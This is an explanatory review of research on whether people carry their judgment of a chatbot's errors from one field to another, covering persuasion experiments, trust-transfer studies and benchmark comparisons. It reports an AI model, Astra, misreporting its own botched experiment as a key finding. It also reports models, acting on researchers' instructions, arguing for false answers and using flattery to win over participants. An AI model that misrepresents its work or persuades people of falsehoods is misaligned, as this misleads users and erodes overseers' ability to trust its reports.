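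On the first question, the models disclosed this in 30.8% of their answers as a financial advisor and 3.5% as a neurosurgeon. Over all four questions, the rates were 61.0% and 24.4%. The model that disclosed it most often, in 73.6% of its answers across the four professions, still had a gap of 24.5 points between finance and neurosurgery. Diep thinks the likely cause is training that emphasizes disclaimers in financial contexts.

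The audit measured models and not users, as Diep acknowledges, so it shows that the conditions for misplaced trust exist but not that anyone's trust is misplaced. It also differs from the story about savings and symptoms because the gap appeared when Diep had told the models to play human professionals. With no assigned role, they disclosed that they were AIs 99.8% of the time, so someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about both money and health might never encounter the gap. A model can also admit to being an AI without warning that its answer may be wrong, and it could stay in character as a neurosurgeon while giving excellent advice.

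The finance experiment offers some indirect evidence about users. Half of its participants had read that the AI gave advice only when it was highly valuable, and had then seen it give none twice. They had good reason to think better of the advice it did give, but their average confidence in its last two recommendations was 68 out of 100, compared with 71 among people whose AI always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against Diep's hypothesis, because all the questions were about finance and a bare "No advice available" may impress people less than a frank disclaimer.

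A direct test would show two groups the same AI answers to financial questions, with only the first group also seeing the AI's statements about its limits. Both groups would then get identical medical answers, some of them wrong. If Diep is right, the group that saw the statements would accept more of the wrong answers.

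## What people learn from a chatbot that keeps being wrong

The people trained in entomology who saw the system give a run of wrong insect names stayed wary of it even after it improved. They could recognize many of the errors, and the system gave no arguments for its answers. But a chatbot can give arguments for a wrong answer, often on a question the user cannot check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments on what people learn about such a chatbot over five conversations.

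### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (completely unsure) to 100%. Half of the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. Many of the questions had an intuitive answer that was wrong, and participants got only about half right. The participants were 671 psychology undergraduates in the first three experiments and adults recruited online in the fourth.

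Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Participants knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. For each conversation, the researchers gave the model an answer to defend, allowed it to lie and told it never to change sides. In the first four conversations, the model was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how far people then relied on it. Participants with ground-truth feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the others went straight to the next question.

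The table follows a made-up participant in the third experiment through real questions from the study.

| Question | First answer | Correct answer | Always-right advisor | Always-wrong advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sourdough starter doubles daily and fills its jar on day 10. When is the jar half full? | Day 9 | Day 9 | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Does water speed up when it enters a narrower pipe? | Yes | Yes | Agrees | Disagrees |
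| Someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. Does the water level go up or down? | Up | Down | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Which way does a helium balloon move in a car that accelerates forward? | Backwards | Forwards | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Final question: do more people live in the northern or southern hemisphere? | Northern | Northern | Disagrees | Disagrees |

Suppose this participant gets the always-wrong advisor and no feedback. The advisor argues that the jar is half full on day 5. After about a minute of messages, the participant answers again and rates their confidence again. In the canoe conversation, the advisor agrees that the water level goes up, and the participant never learns that both of them are wrong. The final question is the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The advisor now argues that most people live in the southern hemisphere,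 and switching to that answer would be over-reliance.

With feedback, the same participant would have reached the final question knowing that the advisor had been wrong four times in a row and that two of their own confident answers had been wrong.

### Reliance with and without the correct answers

The table shows how often the language model persuaded people to switch on the final question, where it always disagreed with them.

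| Experiment | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people unsure of their answer, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: people unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: people sure and right, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: people sure and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: people mostly sure, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |

In the first two experiments, the final question was among the ones people felt least sure about, and the advisor answered it correctly about half the time. People's confidence averaged just over 20%, so the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The advisor that had been confirmed wrong four times out of four still persuaded 61% of people to switch.

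The third experiment was a harder test for the advisor because people's initial answers were correct and they were 95% confident on average. Only about 3% would have switched by chance. With feedback, the advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 21% to switch, which is not reliably above chance. The advisor that had always been right persuaded 67% to give up their correct answer.

Without feedback, people relied on the always-wrong advisor more than the always-right one (48% to 38%), but this difference is probably noise. The comparison included only 97 people, and if the advisor's record made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in three (p = .351). By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from a 10-point drop in reliance on the always-wrong advisor to a 30-point rise. The study may have missed a modest drop, but not one close to the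 46-point drop with feedback.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it rather than gain more. The first two experiments fit this, because an always-right advisor with feedback did only slightly better than any advisor without it, though it had little room to do better. In the third experiment, reliance with feedback was 29 points higher on the always-right advisor and 27 points lower on the always-wrong one. Both differences are about three times their standard error, so confirmed successes seem to have raised reliance about as much as confirmed errors lowered it.

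The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. GPT-5 was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a half-right one. Human advisors with a perfect record persuaded 51% of people, against 45% for those with a half-right one, a difference that could be due to chance. People may think that a machine's past performance is a better guide to its next answer than a person's is. Many of the human advisors also argued badly even when their assigned answer was true. One said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Human advisors made false statements in 35% of these conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

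### Why self-rated knowledge made no difference

At the end, participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability. Those who reported more study had been more accurate and more confident on the original questions, but they were no better at resisting the advisor across the three subjects combined (p = .40). The link between study and resistance was close to zero in physics (p = .65) and logic (p = .92). In probability, people who had studied more were persuaded more often (p = .036), though this may be due to chance because it was one of several tests.

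This result is only weak evidence against the idea that expertise protects people, because the study included very few experts. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", the top level, and 19% were "none". The ratings were also a poor guide to who knew the answers. Going by the published coefficients, each step up the five-point scale went with about 1 point more confidence and 2 points more accuracy. Such a small advantage could hardly have a visible effect on persuasion.

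The choice of questions removed most of whatever advantage experts had. Each person's first four conversations covered two confident answers that were right and two that were wrong, so a physics student who had made only two confident mistakes would have discussed as many as someone who had made ten. The analysis also counts resistance to true and false claims together, although an expert should accept the true ones and resist the false ones. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists accepted fewer wrong diagnoses and more right ones than other doctors did. A measure that combined the two would have hidden much of their skill.

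Another reason for caution is that the advisor was instructed to hold its position and win the user's trust, while an ordinary chatbot may back down when a knowledgeable user objects to a mistake. These instructions probably made the advisor's errors harder to resist. Jones and colleagues point out that its errors could also have been less persuasive than an ordinary chatbot's, since an AI may argue better for an answer it has chosen itself, including one it got wrong by accident.

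### What did protect people

People who were confident in a correct answer were harder to mislead. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the language model disagreed with the participant and its record could not be used to tell whether it was right this time. From these, they estimated how often it would persuade people at different levels of confidence.

| Participant's first answer | Persuaded when 50% confident | Persuaded when 90% confident |
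|---|---|---|
| Right, so the advisor argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the advisor argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |

People who were 50% confident in their answer gave it up almost as readily for a false claim as for a true one, with a difference of about 1 point. These people were fairly sure of their answer, since 0% on this scale means having no idea which answer is right and 50% corresponds to about a 75% chance of being right. At 90% confidence, true claims were more persuasive than false ones by about 17 points, but the advisor would still talk 60% of people out of a correct answer.

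Confidence was a poor sign of knowledge in this study, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But confidence affected resistance to the advisor much more when people were right than when they were wrong. Someone who is sure of a correct answer often has good reasons for it, and those reasons may expose a weakness in the advisor's argument. This suggests that knowledge protects people when it bears on the exact question, even though a broad rating of how much physics they had studied did not predict resistance.

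The discussion itself seems to matter too. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint giving the advisor's answer, with no argument. In the first four rounds without feedback, false hints persuaded people slightly more often than true ones (32% against 25%). In full conversations, the advisor persuaded people in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Arguing therefore made the advisor more persuasive even when it was wrong, but the increase was much larger when it was right.

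Part of the truth's advantage arose because GPT-4.5 sometimes broke its instructions and admitted that it was wrong, nearly always when it was defending a falsehood. When it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. Excluding the conversations in which it conceded, the overall advantage of truth falls just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence becomes slightly stronger. GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations, so users could not count on a model with the same instructions to admit that it was wrong.

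People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also resisted more. A person one standard deviation above average was about 4 points less likely to be persuaded. After correcting for the number of traits tested, the effect on switching was just short of significant (p = .054), but the effect on changes in confidence remained significant (p = .009). The published analysis does not show whether these people were better at spotting falsehoods or just harder to persuade of anything. When the model opened with a compliment, the odds that it would win the argument were about 2.5 times as high, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

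### Resisting false claims without losing trust

The finding closest to Gell-Mann amnesia comes from the groups without feedback. In the second experiment, the always-right advisor won 83% of its disagreements over the first four conversations, and the always-wrong one won only 53%. People were evidently resisting some of the false claims. Yet on the final question, the always-right advisor persuaded 90% and the always-wrong one 89%. In the third experiment, the early gap was also large, at 81% to 48%, and there was again no reliable gap at the end.

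The second experiment resembles Crichton's story more closely. Participants went from questions they were 93% confident about to one they were 23% confident about, much as the newspaper reader turns from physics to foreign news. But this is transfer between questions, not between a home field and an outside field. Participants could be sure of an answer about a canoe without canoes being their home field, and half of these confident answers were wrong.

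Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. They may have needed someone else to confirm its errors. This explanation is plausible, and it differs from forgetting. In the second experiment, participants followed the always-wrong advisor as often as the always-right one, even though they rated it as making errors more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

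A simpler explanation is that people had little evidence against the advisor. Each person disagreed with it only twice before the final question. At the rates in the third experiment, people kept their own answer about once on average with the always-wrong advisor and about 0.4 times with the always-right one. To them, the two advisors differed by less than one error in four conversations.

A standard formula shows how little this should change anyone's mind. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how people should revise their view of an AI's accuracy:

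new estimate = (weight × first estimate + right answers) ÷ (weight + all answers)

Suppose someone first expects the advisor to be right 80% of the time, gives that estimate the weight of 10 earlier answers, and then counts each new answer as right unless they rejected it. After four conversations, their estimate would be (8 + 3) ÷ 14, or 79%, for the always-wrong advisor and (8 + 3.6) ÷ 14, or 83%, for the always-right one. With feedback, the estimates would be 57% and 86%. Without it, even a perfectly rational person would therefore treat the two advisors almost alike, and an experiment with 97 people would have little chance of detecting the difference.

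In the second experiment, people had almost no idea of the answer to the final question, so following an advisor they thought was wrong fairly often could still have seemed better than guessing. That would explain the 89%, and it may also explain why people in the first experiment followed an always-wrong advisor 61% of the time even though they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. It can't explain the third experiment, where people were sure of their answer. People might also see a mistake about pipes as weak evidence of how reliable an advisor is on geography.

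People may have learned something about the chatbot before the final question. In the third experiment, true and false claims were about equally persuasive in the first conversation without feedback (65% and 59%), but the gap grew over the next three, as would happen if people were gradually losing trust in the always-wrong advisor or gaining it in the always-right one. In the second experiment, the gap was there from the start and did not grow, which suggests that people were judging each claim on its merits. There is too little data on each conversation to tell which explanation is right.

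### When disagreement gives a bad advisor away

People without feedback can still judge an advisor by comparing its answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, describe how this could work. If someone is 80% sure of an answer and an advisor disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the advisor is right. Repeated disagreement therefore suggests a bad advisor when the person is sure of their answers, but is only weak evidence of one when they are guessing.

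How much people can learn in this way depends on how often they are right themselves. On questions with two possible answers, and if the person and the advisor make their errors independently:

agreement = (both right) + (both wrong) = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here, *a* is the person's accuracy and *b* is the advisor's. The table compares advisors that are right 60% and 80% of the time.

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with the 60% advisor | Agreement with the 80% advisor | Difference |
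|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | 8 points |
| 95% | 59% | 77% | 18 points |

An expert who is right 95% of the time has a good chance of noticing which advisor is worse from how often each one agrees with them, but a person who is right half the time cannot. In the experiments with the always-wrong chatbot, everyone was right half the time. Participants were right on exactly two of the first four questions, and every advisor agreed with them on exactly two, so an advisor that was never right agreed as often as one that was never wrong. Jones and colleagues say that this control may have blocked a source of learning. The control makes the effect of feedback easier to isolate, but the result may not hold for experts in their own field, who could see that a chatbot kept contradicting things they knew.

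The older experiments suggest that people do judge advisors by how often the advisors agree with them. Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 volunteers judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, a task they got right about 70% of the time. The volunteers then heard recorded advice from advisors who were right either 60% or 80% of the time. The more accurate advisors had more influence, and feedback made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, some advisors often agreed with participants without being accurate. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often advisors agreed with them and not on accuracy, although the accurate advisors still had somewhat more influence on their answers.

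In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found the same habit with an AI that was not a chatbot. They had 301 people predict whether participants in speed dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about. The AI was right on 70% in every group, but it matched the usual human prediction on 40%, 70% or 100%, depending on the group. Nobody received feedback. On ten more cases that people found hard to judge, those whose predictions the AI had matched most often were the most willing to switch to its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

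People who had seen an AI contradict their confident judgments relied on it less when they were unsure, even though no one had confirmed that it was wrong. This is evidence against amnesia, though the effect again carried over only between questions on one subject. Relying less on that AI didn't help them, because all the AIs were equally accurate. People relied more on an AI that shared their mistakes, which could be a particular problem outside their own field, where a confident belief is more likely to be false.

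### Feedback that people do not use

People can adjust their reliance on an AI without feedback on every answer. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the AI's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. Participants then relied on the AI more when the figure was higher, and how often the AI agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. An overall accuracy score might therefore help people who use a chatbot in an unfamiliar field and cannot check its individual answers, if the score covers the kind of question they are asking.

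Some people do not seem to use feedback even when they get it every time. Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed data from their three-task experiment, in which participants learned after every decision whether the AI had been right. Participants left 67.3% of their estimates unchanged, and when they did revise, the average revision was close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. The earlier analysis had found that people revised too little on average, which looked like general caution but was largely due to the estimates that did not change.

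People were more likely to change their estimate when the feedback surprised them, but less surprising feedback does not fully explain why some people never changed theirs. Their estimates were about 30 points off at both the start and end of a task, while everyone else's error fell from about 31 points to 21. They may still have learned something but rounded their estimates or tired of moving the slider. Need for cognition was associated with resistance to the persuasive chatbot but did not predict whose estimates stayed the same, so thinking hard about an argument may be a different habit from keeping track of how often its source is wrong.

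## Whether people expect an AI good at one subject to be good at others

A pharmacist who has counted a chatbot's mistakes about drugs still has to decide how much weight to give that count when asking it about tenancy law. The count may be of little use, because a chatbot can be good at one subject and bad at another, but it may also be the best evidence the pharmacist has.

### What a record in one field should imply

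Imagine a list of many chatbots, with each one's accuracy in the home field and in the outside field. The correlation between the two columns, r, is 0 if knowing a chatbot's accuracy in one field is no help in guessing its accuracy in the other. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall together. Suppose a user starts with the same expectation for both fields and is equally unsure about each. Once the user knows how accurate the chatbot is at home, the best estimate for the outside field is:

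outside estimate = first expectation + r × (accuracy at home − first expectation)

The part in brackets is the difference between how well the chatbot did in the user's own field and how well the user expected it to do, and r is the share of that difference that the user should carry over to the other field. The table shows the result for a user who first expected the chatbot to be right 90% of the time in both fields.

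| r | Outside estimate after 80% at home | Outside estimate after 98% at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 95% |
| 1 | 80% | 98% |

Gell-Mann amnesia means acting as if r were 0 when it is higher. If r is 0.6, a user who sees 80% accuracy in their own field and still expects 90% elsewhere is 6 points too optimistic. The legal maxim Crichton quoted, "untruthful in one part, untruthful in all", implies an r of 1. Biswas and colleagues set r at 0, because they expect a rational user to judge each task afresh. Their participants carried over 3 to 4 points in every 10, which, at face value, means they acted as if r were 0.3 or 0.4.

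People can also trust an AI too much without forgetting anything. If r is 0.6, a user who treats it as 1 and sees 98% accuracy in their own field will expect 2 mistakes in every 100 answers outside it, when 5 would be a better guess. The BCG consultants may have reasoned this way when using ChatGPT for data science made them expect more of it on unrelated problems that it could not solve. The same belief would make people too wary of an AI's answers in other fields if it had done badly in their own.

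The formula assumes that the user knows exactly how accurate the chatbot is in their own field, which takes many answers to learn. Suppose the user has seen only 20 answers, of which 16 were right, and gives their initial expectation of 90% the weight of 10 earlier answers. Their estimate for their own field then falls to (9 + 16) ÷ 30, or 83%, and with r at 0.6 their estimate for other fields falls only to 86%. People also draw conclusions from a single answer, which is even weaker evidence.

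How large r should be depends on what the user already knows. A chatbot's accuracy in a field reflects how good it is in general and how good it is at that field in particular. If G is the user's uncertainty about the general part (as a standard deviation, in points) and S is the uncertainty about each field's own part, then:

r = G² ÷ (G² + S²)

Someone who knows nothing about a chatbot might have a G of 10 and an S of 5, which makes r 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. Someone who has read that it is among the best available might have a G of only 3, which makes r 9 ÷ 34, or 0.26. If the chatbot then does 10 points worse than expected in the user's own field, the uninformed user should lower their estimate of its performance outside that field by 8 points, and the informed user should lower theirs by less than 3. An informed user who barely changes that estimate may therefore be right, even if they seem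 to have forgotten the errors they saw.

People who see a chatbot make mistakes in their own field may rightly trust it less in other fields without using it any differently. Suppose a pharmacist notices errors in a chatbot's answers about drugs and lowers their estimate of its accuracy on legal questions from 90% to 84%. If paying a lawyer to check an answer is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 20%, the pharmacist will keep accepting the chatbot's legal answers. An experimenter who recorded only reliance would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the pharmacist had ignored the drug errors when judging the legal answers.

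### An AI partner in a trivia quiz

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured how strongly people expect an AI that does well in one subject to do well in others. In January 2023, 203 American online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on the history of art, video games, cities and math. After every set, they estimated their own score and another player's. The other player was an AI system for about half of them and a person for the rest. More accurate estimates of the other player's scores earned a larger bonus, up to $2. Two-thirds of the participants saw both real scores after each set, and the others got no feedback.

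Participants judged the five best and five worst players from a pilot study. To make the comparison with the AI fair, the researchers matched its accuracy to these players' accuracy in each subject, as the table shows.

| | History of art | Video games | Cities | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong people | 75% | 74% | 71% | 90% | 78% |
| Strong AI | 77% | 73% | 71% | 90% | 78% |
| Weak people | 30% | 51% | 34% | 60% | 44% |
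| Weak AI | 29% | 52% | 31% | 63% | 44% |

The researchers ran six versions of language models, all very old by now, and picked whichever one came closest to the human score in each subject. The strong "AI system" therefore combined the results of four different models, and no single AI had these strengths and weaknesses.

Participants had high expectations of the AI from the start. On average, those without feedback estimated its score at 3.0 points out of 12 above their own, and another person's score at 0.8 points above their own.

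To find out whether participants thought of the other player as having one ability or several, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method that educational testers use to separate how able a student is from how hard a test is. In its basic form, a score depends on the difference between the two:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A player with an ability of 1 answering questions with a difficulty of 0 has a 73% chance of getting each one right and would get about 9 out of 12. If the difficulty rises to 2, the chance falls to 27%, and the player would get about 3 out of 12. Testers start with the scores and look for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce them.

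Kelly and colleagues fitted a model to participants' guesses about the other player instead of to real scores. This gave estimates of how able each participant thought the other player was and how hard the participant thought each set was for that player. They compared a version of the model in which the other player has a single ability with one in which the player has a separate ability for each subject. They fitted both versions to the first 12 sets and used them to predict each participant's guesses on the last four.

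The version with four abilities predicted participants' guesses better for both kinds of player. For guesses about the AI, it typically assigned a probability of about 18% to the score the participant chose, compared with 16% for the version with one ability and 8% for picking one of the 13 possible scores at random. The gain is small, but two other statistical tests gave the same result. People evidently think that an AI can be better at some subjects than others.

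People also expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at others. The version with four abilities includes the correlation between each pair, which is high if participants who think the AI is good at cities also think it is good at art. These correlations were significantly higher for the AI than for people, even among participants who had seen the scores, although the AI and people had nearly the same true pattern of strengths. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

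These correlations differ somewhat from the r in the formula because they compare participants with each other. They would be high if some people were enthusiastic about AI in every subject and others were skeptical in every subject, even if each person planned to judge the subjects separately as the results came in. Changes in the estimates over time are better evidence. Among participants who saw the weak AI's results, estimates fell by similar amounts in all four subjects after the first round, even though the first estimates for math and video games were already too low. Bad results in art and cities therefore seem to have lowered people's estimates for math and video games too.

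Errors in one subject lowered people's trust in the AI on other subjects where those errors weren't relevant, which is close to the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia. This result applies only to trust, not reliance, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer.

Feedback corrected the general level of people's estimates much better than it corrected how those estimates differed between subjects. Participants adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still put the strong AI about 0.6 points above equally strong people, and the weak AI about 0.2 points above equally weak ones. Participants had also seen their own scores 16 times, but those paired with a weak player still thought they did about as well as that player, when they were about 3 points better.

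People's estimates for each subject stayed too close to the AI's overall average. Someone who expected the weak AI to get 44% in every subject would overestimate it by 15 points in art and underestimate it by 19 in math. Some pull toward the average is sensible, because people had seen only 36 answers in each subject before the last round, and a sample that small can be misleading. By a rough calculation, a careful observer would have shrunk the differences between subjects by about a quarter. But people underestimated the real differences more when the other player was an AI than when it was a person, and small samples cannot explain that.

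It is less clear whether the participants' expectation was a bias. The researchers had designed the AI's performance to be as uneven across subjects as a person's, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether real AI systems of the time were more or less even than that. Participants should have learned from the scores they saw, but their initial assumption that an AI's abilities are more closely correlated than a person's may have been reasonable.

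When participants without feedback thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate of another person's score but hardly changed their estimate of the AI's. People seem to assume that what is hard for them is also hard for other people, but not for an AI. Users who are confused by an unfamiliar subject might therefore not suspect that the chatbot could be getting it wrong too.

Kelly and colleagues did not group participants by what they knew, so the study does not identify anyone's own field. But they published their data, and each participant's scores show which subject that person knew best. A new analysis could test whether the AI's failures in a participant's best subject lowered expectations in other subjects more than its failures in their worst subject did. The four subjects were also similar, because every question was multiple-choice trivia. Someone who thinks of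 an AI as a machine for looking up facts has little reason to expect it to perform differently on cities than on art.

### Robots and similar tasks

The pharmacist's two subjects are much less alike than two rounds of a quiz. Soh and colleagues varied the similarity between tasks directly, using robots rather than chatbots. They first presented their experiments at a 2018 conference. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) added to the analysis.

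The 32 participants, recruited on a university campus, saw a real robot in a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment. It had to pick up objects, such as an apple or a glass cup, and find its way around the room. In a separate experiment with a virtual-reality headset, people sat in a simulated self-driving car that had to park or handle junctions, roundabouts and lane merges. Participants sorted the tasks in each setting into easy and difficult. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine with three tasks, watched it either succeed at two others or fail at both, and then rated the first three again.

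Trust changed much more for tasks of the same kind as the one demonstrated. People who had watched the robot fail to grasp a cup lost more trust in its ability to grasp a lemon than in its ability to get to the door. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in another task of the same kind differed from their trust in the demonstrated task by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other kind. Part of that larger gap may have existed before the demonstrations, but an earlier gap cannot explain why trust changed more for tasks of the same kind.

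Soh and colleagues also conclude that trust carries over between categories, to a lesser degree, after both successes and failures. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. A participant who went from 5 to 4 and one who went from 4 to 5 would both count as a 1-point change, so the average change would be above zero even if people merely wavered between two ratings. The comparison between categories avoids this problem, because wavering should affect both about equally.

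The difficulty of the tasks also affected how far trust spread. People who watched the machine succeed at a difficult task expected it to manage easier ones, but success at an easy task raised their trust in difficult ones much less. In the driving experiment, the gap in trust between the demonstrated task and an untested one was 1.25 points when the untested task was easier and 2.43 points when it was harder. After failures, doubts appeared to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was not statistically significant. Gell-Mann amnesia concerns how people respond to failures, so the evidence is weakest on the point most relevant to the claim about chatbots.

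To predict these changes, Soh and colleagues built several models of trust, one of which places every task on a map. When a person watches the robot do one task, trust in every other task changes too, by an amount that depends on how close the two are on the map:

similarity = e^(−distance²)

The similarity works much like r in the formula for chatbots, except that each pair of tasks has its own value. It is 0.78 for tasks half a unit apart, 0.37 at one unit and 0.02 at two units. A disappointment that lowered trust in one task by 10 points would lower trust in the others by about 8, 4 and 0.2 points. The full model also allows for people's initial leanings and keeps trust between 0 and 1.

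The researchers placed the tasks on the map by training the model on participants' ratings and the wording of the task descriptions. They then tested it on people whose ratings had not been used in training. In the household experiment, a model in which trust never changes was off by 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with one general level of trust for all tasks was off by 0.18, and the best version of the map by 0.16. Most of the improvement came from modeling a general level of trust, and knowing which tasks resemble each other added a little more.

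One weakness of the map is that, after training, it predicted that people would be 83% confident in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon", because the wording resembles that of other navigation tasks. People presumably don't make that mistake about robots, because they know how far away the moon is. But when they judge a chatbot in a field they don't know, they may have to rely mostly on the wording of the question. Someone with no legal training may expect a chatbot to find a question about ending a lease as easy as one about renewing it, even if the law is settled on only one of them.

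### How uneven current models are

An AI model that beats another in one subject can be worse in a different one. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into an overall index and separate subject indexes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A programmer who compared the two on code and expected the better one to be better at math too would have been wrong.

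The next version of Astra had a similar profile on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but called it "bad at software engineering". Fable 5, released in June, was uneven in a different way. It ranked first among 152 model configurations in tests by Artificial Analysis, described in Towards AI's *TAI #209*, but did worse than several older models on a banking test. It also scored 45% for avoiding hallucinations, against 64% for the older Opus 4.8. A bank employee who chose the model with the best general reputation would have made a poor choice for work like that in the banking test.

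Scores on different tests are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer use. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored just 12% on the GDPx test when it launched in early November. Much of that difference may come from the tests, because test writers decide how hard to make them. But Astra still fell short on some of the computer tasks, and most people would find filling in an online form far easier than difficult math. The robot experiments suggest that someone who had watched Astra solve hard math problems would expect it to be able to fill in the form, and would sometimes be wrong.

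What a user has learned about a chatbot's errors can also go out of date. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). An architect who tried an AI on a project in 2025 and gave up on it remembers real failures, but much better systems have since replaced that one. Judging a new model by those failures could lead the architect to rely on it too little, both in architecture and in other fields.

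Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which its staff know first-hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch used the requirements it would apply to an employee, and each score is the share of them that the output met. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Every output would have needed revision or been unusable.

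The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. Fable made basic charts so reliably that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it, but when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, which a reader unfamiliar with such experiments might well have believed.

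Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found the same kind of gap in a different subject. Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest models are still uneven, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or hallucinations. Mollick had Fable 5.2 build a website recreating a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI systems checked the site and found no major errors, but the first version was dull, and the model confidently explained the poems' rhythm and wording without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed these faults within minutes of being told about them but had not identified them itself.

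If a chatbot's weaknesses depend more on the kind of task than on the subject, users should apply their experience with one kind of task to similar tasks in other subjects. Success with drug doses, which have a definite answer, would be better evidence that a chatbot can find the notice period in a lease than that it can advise a tenant on whether to settle a dispute. The Epoch tasks and Mollick's trials are too few to establish that the kind of task matters more. Outsiders also may not know which of their questions call for judgment. Someone who had never read Auden, for example, would have had no reason to ask what Auden thought.

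In November, Epoch tested newer versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index. A high overall score therefore did not guarantee that a model could do this particular work.

Two models can also tie on an overall index but differ in one field. For example, Epoch's staff might grade one of them 17 points higher on their own tasks. With so few tasks from one organization, the gap could be quite different elsewhere. An Epoch researcher might still use it to choose a chatbot for a legal question. Expecting the higher-graded model to be 17 points better at law too would mean setting r at 1. The researcher already knows the two models are about equally good in general, so a low r is more sensible. With the informed user's figure of 0.26, the expected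 difference in law is only about 4 points. It would be even smaller after allowing for the chance that a different set of tasks would have narrowed the gap at Epoch.

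## What one right or wrong answer tells people about an AI's other answers

Many users judge a chatbot on far fewer than 20 answers. They ask one question about a subject they know and use the answer to decide whether to ask about something else. One answer should usually change their minds very little. If a user again expects 90% accuracy in every field and gives that expectation the weight of 10 earlier answers, one wrong answer should lower the estimate for the same field to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. It should lower the estimate for another field to 85% if r is 0.6. One right answer should raise either estimate by less than a percentage point.

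### Most single answers change nothing

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people conclude from one answer. They call the result the human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f)

Here, f is the AI model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a question they have not yet asked. The function gives the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly. Comparing it with their belief before seeing the answer to x′ shows how much that answer changed their mind.

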